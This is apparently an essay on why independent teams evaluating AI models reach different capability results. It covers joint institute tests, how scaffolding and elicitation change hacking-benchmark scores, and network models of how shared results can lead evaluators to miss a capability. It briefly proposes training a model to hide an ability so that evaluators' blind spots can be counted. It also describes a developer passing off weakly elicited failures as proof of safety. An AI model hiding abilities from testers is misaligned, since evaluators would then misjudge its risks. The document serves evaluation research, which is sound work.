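Studies of usability testing seem to show the opposite. Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries had 17 professional teams evaluate the same hotel booking website, in an experiment that Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) later reanalyzed. Nine teams watched people use the site, and eight relied on expert review. Together they reported 340 different issues. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports, and 205 were each reported by only one team, including 61 rated serious or critical.

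These teams had chosen their own methods and test users, which could explain much of the variation. In a later study, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental website. The professionals still found mostly different problems, more than 200 in all, and often disagreed about how serious a problem was. These differences must have come from what they noticed and how they judged it. This suggests that a second team of AI evaluators could learn something by reading the first team's transcripts, without running the model again.

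A problem that only one team reports may be a valuable find or a false alarm, and there was no list of the website's actual problems to check it against. No one can count the problems that every team missed, either. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a reference program to compare the others with.

Without an answer key, evaluators can try to estimate what they have missed from how far their findings overlap. Nielsen and Landauer give formulas for this. If one evaluator finds F1 problems on average and two together find F2, then

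q = 2 − F2/F1

and the total number of problems is F1/q. Two evaluators who find 60 problems each and 84 together would estimate q at 0.6 and the total at 100.

The formulas assume that evaluators find problems independently, and the estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. If a shared blind spot hides 30 of the 100 problems from everyone, two evaluators can still find 60 each, but together they will find only about 69. They would then estimate q at about 0.86 and the total at 70, and conclude that they had found almost everything. Nielsen and Landauer saw a mild version of this in their data. Their model tended to underestimate the number of problems, and they found signs of a small positive correlation between what different people noticed.

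When evaluators closely agree, they may have been thorough, or they may all have missed the same things. To find out which, someone could train a model to hide a particular ability, give the model to several teams without telling them what to look for, and count how often they all miss the ability.

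## Do different teams testing the same AI model get different results?

Teams often get different scores from the same model, even when they ask it the same questions. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore found this in late 2024, when each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They were practicing joint testing, so they used public benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities.

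All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Each showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in Singapore's. When the teams shared their code and read one another's transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to pick its final answer out of the text. After this debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, which means that problems with the test had caused most of the errors Singapore first counted against the model.

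On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, told the model to reason before answering, spent extra time improving its prompts, and got 82.7. Debugging could not close this gap because it came from the American team's greater effort on elicitation, not from a mistake.

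### Changing one setting at a time

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented its second exercise, on testing in different languages, in Paris. The network's next exercise, in July 2025, was on hacking. The UK's AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and on an easier set called InterCode-CTF. They started from the same settings, and then each changed different ones to see which affected the results.

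Most did not. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found no significant effect from rewording the prompts or from taking away one of the model's tools, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. But these were small changes. A model without its Python tool, for example, could do much of the same work through the command line. One of the two models did worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. (Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same results, names Model F.)

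Chance visibly affected the results. Each model attempted each task ten times. On InterCode-CTF, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57 percent of the tasks, and the other model did so for 49 percent. Two teams that each made a single attempt would therefore often disagree about whether the model could do a particular task. The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

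The models also ran into faults in the test machines, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The institutes discovered these faults by reading transcripts. They could not have discovered them by comparing scores, because they shared the same test software.

Grading caused further disagreement. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private data, one AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 23 percent of cases and another on about 28 percent. In most languages, the AI judges were more lenient than the humans. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), who later ran their own joint test on leaks, add that people can disagree about what counts as a failure on a given task.

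### What better elicitation can find

Small changes had little effect in the 2025 exercise, but several weeks of work on elicitation can change a result greatly. The clearest example is a 2024 study by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's hacking abilities. It used InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 high-school-level puzzles. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them, and Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. A third group had built special interactive tools for its agent, which solved 72 of 100. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85, or 95 percent.

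These figures exaggerate the effect of elicitation, because the groups used different models and left out different tasks. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, also give results for a single model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 tasks, which make a fairer comparison:

- With a design close to the benchmark's original one and a single attempt per task, it solved 26.
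- With the same design and ten attempts, it solved 43.
- With five attempts, more tools, more steps, a full record of its earlier actions, and prompts to plan and reason before acting, it solved 79.

No single change explains the gain. When the researchers removed one feature at a time from their best design, which used a stronger model for planning, the agent solved three to eight fewer tasks. This may be one reason the institutes, which changed one setting at a time, saw so little effect.

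Two problems weaken the result somewhat. The researchers suspected that some of the puzzles were in the models' training data, and when they asked an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of these were probably just easy. They also seem to have tuned their agent on the tasks they used for scoring. But the training data was the same for every GPT-4o run, so it can't easily explain a rise from 26 to 79.

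A few months later, in March 2025, Palisade invited other teams to compete on 20 hacking challenges over 48 hours for a prize fund of $7,500. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, one solved 18 and two solved 14. One of the agents that solved 14 used the Palisade design that had solved nearly all of InterCode-CTF. Palisade had used that design to set the difficulty and expected AI to solve about half of the challenges. If Palisade had relied on that agent alone, it would have missed five challenges that other agents could solve.

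Effort did not predict success very well. One team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another participant spent 17, but both solved 19 tasks. A second Palisade entry, an off-the-shelf coding assistant with a suitable prompt, also solved 19.

Results varied more in the second competition, which had 62 challenges. An outside team's agent solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for this. All three of its agents shared this weakness, so an evaluator using only them would have reported a success rate of at most 8 percent, when the outside team's agent reached 32 percent.

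Petrov and Volkov cite a similar case, in which Meta reported that models succeeded on 5 percent of one kind of software attack and 24 percent of another. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, raised these figures to 100 and 76 percent by changing the scaffolding, which is the software around the model. The problem seems to persist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber ability out of some models than testers had measured before release.

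### When two institutes choose different tasks

The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. They helped each other with methods but ran separate tests, and in their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)) they reached different conclusions about whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models.

The American institute used Cybench and gave each model ten attempts per task. o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks, and the best earlier model solved 14. The British institute used 47 tasks, including 32 it had developed privately. On tasks suitable for a technical person without security training, o1 solved 79 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90 percent. At the next difficulty level, o1 solved 36 percent and Claude solved 46 percent, although the report's summary gives 46 percent for both. The British institute said these differences were within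 the margin of error.

o1 looked like an advance in hacking in the American results but not in the British ones. The choice of tasks probably explains most of this difference. Three of the Cybench tasks, all about cryptography, were solved only by o1. The British tasks also covered skills such as working with networks and operating systems. Chance may have played a part too, since o1 solved one of the three tasks in only one attempt out of ten. Elicitation is a less likely explanation, because both institutes used the same simple kind of scaffolding.

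In 2026 the two institutes reached the same conclusion about the cyber ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it close to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports the same on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI would have put the model four months behind the leaders based on the short tasks alone, but estimated a gap of almost seven months after including the long attacks.

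### When a developer and an outsider disagree

In 2026, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published benchmark results suggesting that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

The disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result. V4 Pro was one percentage point behind Opus 4.6 on that test, but 16 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model, or the model may have learned from public benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to new problems. CAISI has a stake of its own as part of the US government, but it committed to its set of tests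 in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

Similarly, Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. But the model's scores in CAISI's math tests were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which did little more than tell the model how to format its answer.

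Neither case allows a direct comparison on dangerous capabilities. Z.ai published no cyber results, and DeepSeek did not report results on CAISI's hacking benchmark.

### Sorting the causes

Two teams may also be testing different versions or configurations of a model under the same name. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, while a team with only the public versions would have had to test with those safeguards on. The two institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, and they had to adapt their software to it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 AISI could not confirm how well GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked because the version it had was configured wrongly.

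| Cause | Example | Can a second team expose it? | Would a common protocol remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | GPT-4o solved 26 or 79 of the same 85 tasks | Yes, if it tries other approaches | It removes the difference, but a weak protocol makes every team miss the ability |
| Tools and test machines | Palisade's agents could not work with other machines | Yes, if it builds its own | Only if the common tools work |
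| Scoring | Singapore's math score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent | Yes | Mostly |
| Choice of tasks | o1 led on the American tasks but not the British ones | Yes | Yes, but teams cover less ground |
| Model version | The institutes tested an early o1 | Yes, if both know which version they have | Yes, if the developer supplies the same one |
| Safeguards | CAISI switched some of them off | Yes | Yes, if every team gets the same access |
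| Chance | About half of InterCode-CTF tasks had mixed results | Yes | Only by requiring more attempts |

A common protocol is most useful for the model version, safeguards and scoring, because differences between teams on these provide no information about the model. It is least useful for elicitation, because the team with the higher score has usually found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. If three teams report that a model solves 10, 12 and 40 percent of a set of tasks, and the 40 percent is genuine, the average of 21 percent is a poor estimate of what an attacker could do with the model.

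This evidence comes from very few comparisons. Of those described here, only the 2024 pilot gives separate scores from several institutes for one model on the same questions, and those questions covered math and reading. The Palisade competitions are the closest equivalent for hacking, but the teams did not all use the same model, so their results reflect differences between models as well as differences in elicitation. In biology there is almost nothing to compare. The British institute withheld its findings on o1, as it had in a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month earlier (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). There seems to be no published study in which several teams used their own methods to look for the same dangerous capability in the same leading model. Without one, we don't know how often a second evaluator finds what the first one missed.

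### Comparable results or independent ones?

The institutes in the network want results that others can repeat and compare. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists repeatability as a point of agreement among them, and its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agreed methods should make evaluations more comparable. But UK AISI also wrote in 2024 that approaching the problem from several angles has great value, and it is hard to have both. If all teams use the same prompts and software, a difference between two models' scores is more likely to be real, but a flaw in those prompts or that software will make every team miss the same ability.

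The network, now called NAAIMES, published its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but let prompts and settings vary when they want a model's best performance. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and show little about what that model can do.

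This division is sensible, and hacking competitions already use it. Each team builds its agent as it likes, but a challenge counts as solved only if the agent submits the right string, so anyone can compare the scores. This is harder to do in biology, where an AI judge often grades open-ended answers. If every team uses the same judge and it is too lenient, all their scores will be too high. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to check a sample of the judge's decisions against human ones. The guidance leaves out red teaming and gives only limited help with testing AI agents, where teams have the most freedom in elicitation and may need help most.

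Some of the other advice makes teams more alike. NAAIMES recommends shared software such as Inspect, AISI's free program for running evaluations, because teams that write their own introduce more bugs. CAISI uses Inspect too, including for a hacking benchmark on which it tested GLM-5.2. So when CAISI and AISI agree about that model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams with nothing in common. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the model. The two institutes have since jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Joint work saves effort, but if both institutes rely on a single test, neither can catch the other's mistakes by getting a different result.

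NAAIMES also tells evaluators to check their early results against the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate any large discrepancy. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro before running tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and the same check would probably have caught Singapore's mistake in 2024. But a team that looks for faults only when its score differs from the others can miss a fault that they all share. If all three institutes had cut off Llama's reasoning at the same point, their scores might well have matched, and they would have had little reason to read the transcripts.

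## How can sharing early results lead everyone to the wrong answer?

Seeing other teams' results early can hide a shared fault, and it can also change what a team concludes and which tests it runs next. People who see only one another's conclusions may copy them and ignore their own evidence. If people share all their evidence, a chance run of misleading results may persuade everyone to stop collecting more. Either way, a group can settle on a wrong answer even though everyone in it is honest and reasons well.

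### Copying other people's verdicts

Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), describes a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce whether they think the bag holds more red or blue. They hear earlier announcements but never see earlier draws, and each wins a reward for being right.

Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the two draws together contain either three reds and three blues or four reds and two blues. That is enough reason for the fourth person to say red. The second and third people would have said red after any draw except three blues, so their announcements add only a little evidence for red. The fourth person therefore says red too, and the people who come later never learn about the two blue marbles.

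Suppose the bag is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and people put their marbles back. After the first five people announce red, the odds are about ten to one that the bag is mostly red. Drawing three blue marbles, the strongest evidence anyone can get for blue, would only divide those odds by eight, so from the sixth person on, everyone says red whatever they draw. A hundred announcements of red then contain no more information than the first five. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five people will all say red about 6 percent of the time.

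A person is in an information cascade when the evidence from other people's choices is so strong that their own evidence can't change what they should do. Anyone who announced what their own evidence suggested anyway would help the people choosing after them, but would be more likely to be wrong.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review a simpler version that is easy to apply to evaluators. Each evaluator in a line tests the same AI model, and each test points to the right verdict with probability p. The evaluators announce only "capable" or "not capable", and they follow their own test if the earlier verdicts leave them undecided. Once one verdict leads by two, everyone afterward copies it. The chance that they copy the right one is

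p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Suppose evaluators report one after another, each seeing the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and each test is right 60 percent of the time. On average, fewer than four evaluators use their own results before the rest start copying, and the verdict they copy is right 69 percent of the time. If 101 evaluators instead pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be right 98 percent of the time. The order of the results also affects the verdict. If the first two tests point to "capable" and the next two to "not capable", every evaluator reports "capable", and reversing the order reverses the verdict.

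Cascades rest on so little evidence that one new public result, about as strong as a single test, can be enough to make people reconsider. A wrong cascade will also end if someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier verdicts. Capability tests sometimes provide such evidence. For example, a model's successful break-in to a test network proves that it has that ability. But someone has to run the test first, and Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people have less reason to gather their own evidence when they can see what others chose.

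In laboratory versions of the marble game, groups waste information much as the theory predicts. Zollman reports that some participants trust their own draw over the crowd, which helps the people after them, but that participants also give too much weight to announcements made late in the line.

People can avoid a cascade by sharing the evidence itself. If they showed one another their marbles, a long enough line of people would almost certainly get the answer right. Evaluators can do the same by publishing success rates and transcripts along with their verdicts. But this may work less well for evaluators, because they choose what to test based partly on what they expect to find, whereas everyone draws three marbles whatever they believe.

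### When nobody tries the uncertain option

The economists Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbors*, modeled people who choose repeatedly between two options. One option is well understood and pays off half the time. The other is uncertain. It pays off with probability π, which is more than one half, if it is the better option, and with probability 1 − π if it is the worse one. Each round has three steps:

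1. Each person chooses the option that they think is more likely to be better.
2. They see their own result and the results of their neighbors, who are the people they have links to.
3. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Each success with the uncertain option multiplies the odds in its favor by π/(1 − π), and each failure divides them by the same number.

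Results from the well-understood option don't change anyone's mind about the uncertain one, because the well-understood option performs equally well whether the uncertain one is better or worse. If everyone comes to think the uncertain option is less than 50% likely to be better, nobody tries it, so the group gets no more evidence about it and never goes back to it.

Zollman applied this model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He imagined four medical researchers, A to D, who can work on an old treatment or a new one that may be better. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but each gets an unlucky result that has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

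| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | Works on | Belief after seeing both results | Belief without the other researchers' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Each bad result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two bad results reduce them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. D therefore gives up along with everyone else, and the group loses the better treatment. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the mistake. The chance that both C and D are unlucky is 0.4², or 16 percent.

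If each experiment in the example favors the new treatment with probability 0.6 and otherwise counts against it, the chance that the group abandons the treatment can be calculated. When the four share everything, they give up for good once failures outnumber successes by two, which has a probability of (0.4/0.6)², or 44 percent. If C and D work in isolation, C gives up once failures outnumber successes by one, which has a probability of 67 percent, and D gives up at two, which again has a probability of 44 percent. The group loses the treatment only if both give up, which has a probability of 30 percent. However, in about half of all cases only one of them gives up, so they would still have to share their results eventually.

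Bala and Goyal give a more extreme example. In an infinite line of people, each person sees the results of their two neighbors and of the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. Everyone starts out slightly in favor of the uncertain option, which is better. If all five members of the Royal Family fail in the first round, everyone has seen at least five failures and at most three successes, so they all drop the option forever. With π = 0.6 and initial beliefs between 0.50 and 0.69, the chance of this is about 1 percent, even though 60 percent of first-round attempts succeeded. Without the Royal Family, the line would almost certainly settle on the better option. A few institutes whose reports every evaluator reads could have a similar effect.

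### Reliability and speed

Zollman then used simulations to find out how the pattern of links affects small groups. He gave people random initial beliefs, made the uncertain option the better one, and ran each simulation 10,000 times. A run ended in failure if everyone dropped the uncertain option, and in success if everyone became more than 99.99 percent sure that it was better. He began with three communication networks:

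- In the cycle, people form a circle and see only the results of the person on each side.
- In the wheel, one member of the circle also has a link to everyone else.
- In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

The cycle found the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network much faster than the cycle. The exact probabilities depend on the payoffs, but the order stayed the same when Zollman varied the payoffs.

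To check that this was not peculiar to three networks, he tried every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density, which is the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure. Sparse networks succeeded more often than dense ones, which later became known as the Zollman effect. They were only slightly more reliable, though, and took much longer. All the six-person networks succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of runs, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

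A dense network is less reliable because misleading results from bad luck reach everyone at once. Zollman compared the complete network of six people, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results from the uncertain option, about four times as many people changed their choice in the complete network. When only one person was still trying the uncertain option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round. In a sparse network, people who haven't seen the disappointing results keep trying the option, and their results can later persuade the others to return to it. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, so the group takes longer to agree.

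Sparse networks have this advantage only when the uncertain option is better. If the familiar option is better, every group in the model ends up choosing it, and more links only make this happen sooner. Zollman therefore recommends sharing widely when speed matters or when people's initial opinions are probably close to the truth.

In Kitcher's model, scientists divide their work because some of them choose a less promising method in the hope of a prize. Researchers in Zollman's model always work on the method they think is best, and they stay divided because they have seen different evidence.

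### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman later used the example of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century some scientists suspected that bacteria caused them, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly.

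For the next few decades, doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began giving patients antibiotics in 1958, could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman argued that Palmer's study had been too influential, and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or found it convincing.

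This story illustrates the model well, but it probably isn't what happened. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a variant. The search covered only papers in English from one database, but it suggests that most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

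Researchers had other reasons to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other scientists could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had also found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to cure ulcers. Early failures may have helped turn researchers away from the right answer, as in the model. But nobody has shown that the researchers would have done better by sharing less.

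Radomski and colleagues add that when more people read a flawed study, one of them is more likely to spot the flaw. Palmer himself cited a paper in which two researchers had already warned about the stain. Zollman's model leaves this out, because the people in it can see that an experiment failed but cannot ask whether it was done badly. Radomski and colleagues also think other historical examples of harm from too much sharing would be hard to find. Without such examples, the model shows that this harm is possible, but not that it is common.

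### Disagreement that never ends

Stubbornness can protect a group from bad luck in the same way as a sparse network, because people with firm opinions don't give up on an option after a few failures. Zollman tested this in 2010 with a model in which people were unsure how good either option was and could start with weak or firm beliefs.

When groups of seven started with weak beliefs, the cycle again did best and the complete network did worst. The order reversed when people could start as confident as someone who had seen up to 14 experiments. Stubborn people in the complete network kept trying both options long enough to find out which was better, and then had enough shared evidence to agree. In the cycle, stubborn people saw too few results to change their minds, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

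Zollman concluded that a group needs transient diversity, a period in which its members pursue different options before they agree. If this period is too short, it causes premature convergence, in which the group settles on one option before testing the others fairly. If it never ends, the group never reaches an answer. Either limited sharing or firm beliefs can keep members pursuing different options for long enough, but both together can keep them from ever agreeing. So evaluators who withhold results should be willing to change their minds once they see one another's results.

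### From treatments to capability tests

For evaluators, the uncertain option may be an elicitation method. Suppose four teams know roughly how well prompting works, but don't know whether retraining the model on hacking tasks would work better or worse. Two teams try retraining, and both fail because they chose poor training data. If they tell the others immediately, all four may settle on prompting, and nobody will learn that a third attempt with better data would have worked.

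The uncertain option may also be a whole category of risk. If two teams fail to get useful biological advice from a model, the rest may decide to spend their three weeks on hacking, where they can expect to find something. In both examples, the group's mistake is to miss a capability.

Copying apparent success can also narrow a group's search. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who build theories from their own data and copy parts of one another's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, and in every version of the simulation they thought their theories were more accurate than they were. When they strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful, they overrated them more and explored fewer alternatives. They got rid of poor explanations quickly but failed to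 find better ones. Evaluators might make the same mistake if they all adopted whichever scaffolding scored best on a familiar benchmark, since it might work badly on untried tasks.

Zollman's model fits capability testing only loosely. The researchers in his model can learn about the new treatment only by trying it, but evaluators have other sources of evidence. A better prompt may reveal an ability that two attempts at retraining failed to bring out, or users may discover it after release. Discovery after release is dangerous, but it can still correct a wrong answer.

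A testing institute can also assign someone to run a test that will probably find nothing, just to make sure. The people in the model never do this, because Bala and Goyal kept the mathematics manageable by assuming that everyone chooses whatever looks best in the current round. A real team of six with three weeks may behave much the same way, though.

In another respect, the model may understate the danger, because it treats every failure as independent evidence. If two teams fail because they use the same faulty training software, their failures should count as one piece of evidence. If D had known that C's experiment failed for the same reason as hers, she would have kept her belief at 0.56 and tried again. Evaluators who don't know why others failed may count a shared flaw twice and give up too soon.

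The largest difference between Zollman's simulations and capability testing is time. In a simulation, the chance that a treatment works never changes, and the groups can take hundreds of rounds to agree. Evaluators may have time for only a few rounds before a developer has to decide whether to release a model, so a sparse network could leave them without an agreed answer by then. A few months later there will be a new model, on which a method that failed before may work. This gives evaluators a second chance that Zollman's simulated researchers never get, but only if someone tries the abandoned method again.

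## When does limiting communication help a group, and what does it cost?

The case for organizations keeping results from one another relies heavily on Zollman's simulations. To test how far it extends, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his 2007 model with different payoffs, sample sizes and group sizes, at least 10,000 times for each combination. They compared the sparse cycle with the complete network and could not detect the Zollman effect at most of the settings they plotted.

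### A small effect on hard problems

In Zollman's simulations, the familiar option succeeded half the time and the better one succeeded with probability 0.501. Suppose each person tries an option 1,000 times per round. On average, the uncertain option will succeed 501 times if it is better than the familiar one and 499 times if it is worse. Chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so people learn very little from one round.

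The cycle's advantage over the complete network shrinks quickly as the options' success rates move apart. In groups of ten, with a success rate of 0.51 for the better option, the cycle succeeded less than 2 percentage points more often. From 0.525 upward, where the expected counts differ by at least 50, there was no difference. The cycle's advantage was larger with smaller batches, because people who tried an option only ten or twenty times before choosing again often acted on short runs of bad luck.

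The effect also fades in larger groups, because they are likely to include a more optimistic member. In a complete network everyone has the same evidence, so the group drops the uncertain option only when its most optimistic member does. Say she starts with odds of O to 1 that the option is better, and gives up when her odds fall to even or below. At that point the option is at least as likely to be worse as better, so the probability that the option is better and she gives up on it can't exceed the probability that it is worse. She started out thinking the option was O times as likely to be better as worse. If it is in fact better, the chance that she ever gives up is therefore at most 1/O, and it is close to 1/O when each round provides little evidence.

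If N people start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/O for the most optimistic person is about 1/(N − 1). This gives a failure rate of about 11 percent for ten people and 1 percent for a hundred. A group of a hundred almost always includes someone too confident to be put off by early failures. Consistent with this estimate, in simulations with 100 people and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle was right in every run but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

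Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so it may persist at a level too small for them to detect. They conclude that people should worry somewhat less about it, since nobody knows which real communities resemble the settings where it appears.

### When more contact helps

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) changed how the simulated people choose. Each of eight people usually takes the option with the best average so far but sometimes tries the other one. The cycle performs better when they rarely experiment, but the complete network performs better when they experiment often, because a group that keeps experimenting won't abandon an option for good and can only gain from seeing more results. When Rosenstock and colleagues compared people who experimented 5 percent of the time with people who did so 35 percent of the time, both network effects shrank as the better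 option became easier to recognize.

More contact also helps when someone in the group is trying to mislead the others. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner give the example of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomized trials with over 2,000 women had found no evidence that it worked, and the largest found that it caused more miscarriages. Drug companies kept promoting it, and doctors wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year through the 1960s.

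In one simulation, doctors choose between two drugs, and a company tests only its own drug, which is slightly worse, and exaggerates the results. If every doctor prescribes the better drug, all new data on the worse one come from the company, and eventually these data persuade a doctor to try it. Her honest results then counteract the company's claims for everyone who sees them. Six doctors used the better drug 42 percent of the time when they were connected in a wheel, and 63 percent of the time when each was connected to all the others, because fewer of them had to try the worse drug to counteract the company's claims.

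Letting doctors decide whom to trust helped much more. In this version, doctors gave less weight to a source whenever its results differed too much from their beliefs. When the company was more biased, doctors in a fixed network almost never used the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust used it 80 percent of the time. Some doctors still trusted the company because its data had shaped their beliefs from the start.

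A developer that wants its model to look safe could act like the company in the simulation by presenting the model's failure under weak elicitation as proof that it lacks a capability. Outside evaluators would then have good reason to share their results with one another. But they should be careful about dismissing surprising results, because a better elicitation method will also produce them. Unlike the simulated doctors, evaluators can read transcripts to find out why a result is surprising.

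### Keeping options open without hiding results

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that Zollman's advice to share less is odd, because it helps only when good data are scarce, so people would be ignoring data exactly when they have little. They suggest that groups instead require more evidence before dropping an option, or include people who keep investigating an option that looks worse.

Zollman's example of four medical researchers shows how much a higher standard of evidence can help. The group lost the better treatment 44 percent of the time when they shared every result at once, and 30 percent of the time when the two who tried it worked in isolation. Suppose instead that these two must each run ten experiments before anyone can change treatments, and that everyone then sees all twenty results. There is about a 13 percent chance that those results lead everyone to give up on the better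 treatment. Even allowing for bad luck later, the group does much better than under isolation, and nobody ignores any data. The drawback is that the two must run all twenty experiments even if the treatment is bad.

Stubborn people can also keep a group from dropping an option, but the right amount of stubbornness is hard to achieve. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) reviews simulations in which people tend to ignore evidence against their beliefs. Groups became more accurate when this tendency was moderate but split into camps that never agreed when it was strong. Limiting communication carries the same risk. Wu and O'Connor therefore don't recommend encouraging bias, and they suspect that restricting communication among scientists will often do more harm than good.

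One person facing Zollman's choice alone can do well by mostly using the option that looks best and occasionally trying the others. A group that shares everything can copy this strategy by assigning a few members to always work on the less promising options and report to the rest. Someone has to make these assignments, members may disagree about which options are unpromising, and those assigned to them may receive less credit. Assigned exploration is easier inside a single testing institute than in a scattered scientific field because these difficulties are smaller there.

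Wu and O'Connor also describe a model in which a small group reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own. That group reaches the truth more often than the others, who have less evidence and so spend longer trying poor options. The secretive group benefits from the diversity this creates, while the others bear the burden of it. AI developers are in a similar position to the secretive group, because they can read what outside evaluators publish while keeping many of their own test results private.

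### Searching a rugged landscape

In much elicitation work, a team combines many decisions rather than choosing between two options. It decides, for example, which tools to give the model, how to word its instructions and how many steps to allow. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups that search through combinations like these, and Wu (2023) explains and extends their model in *Better than Best*.

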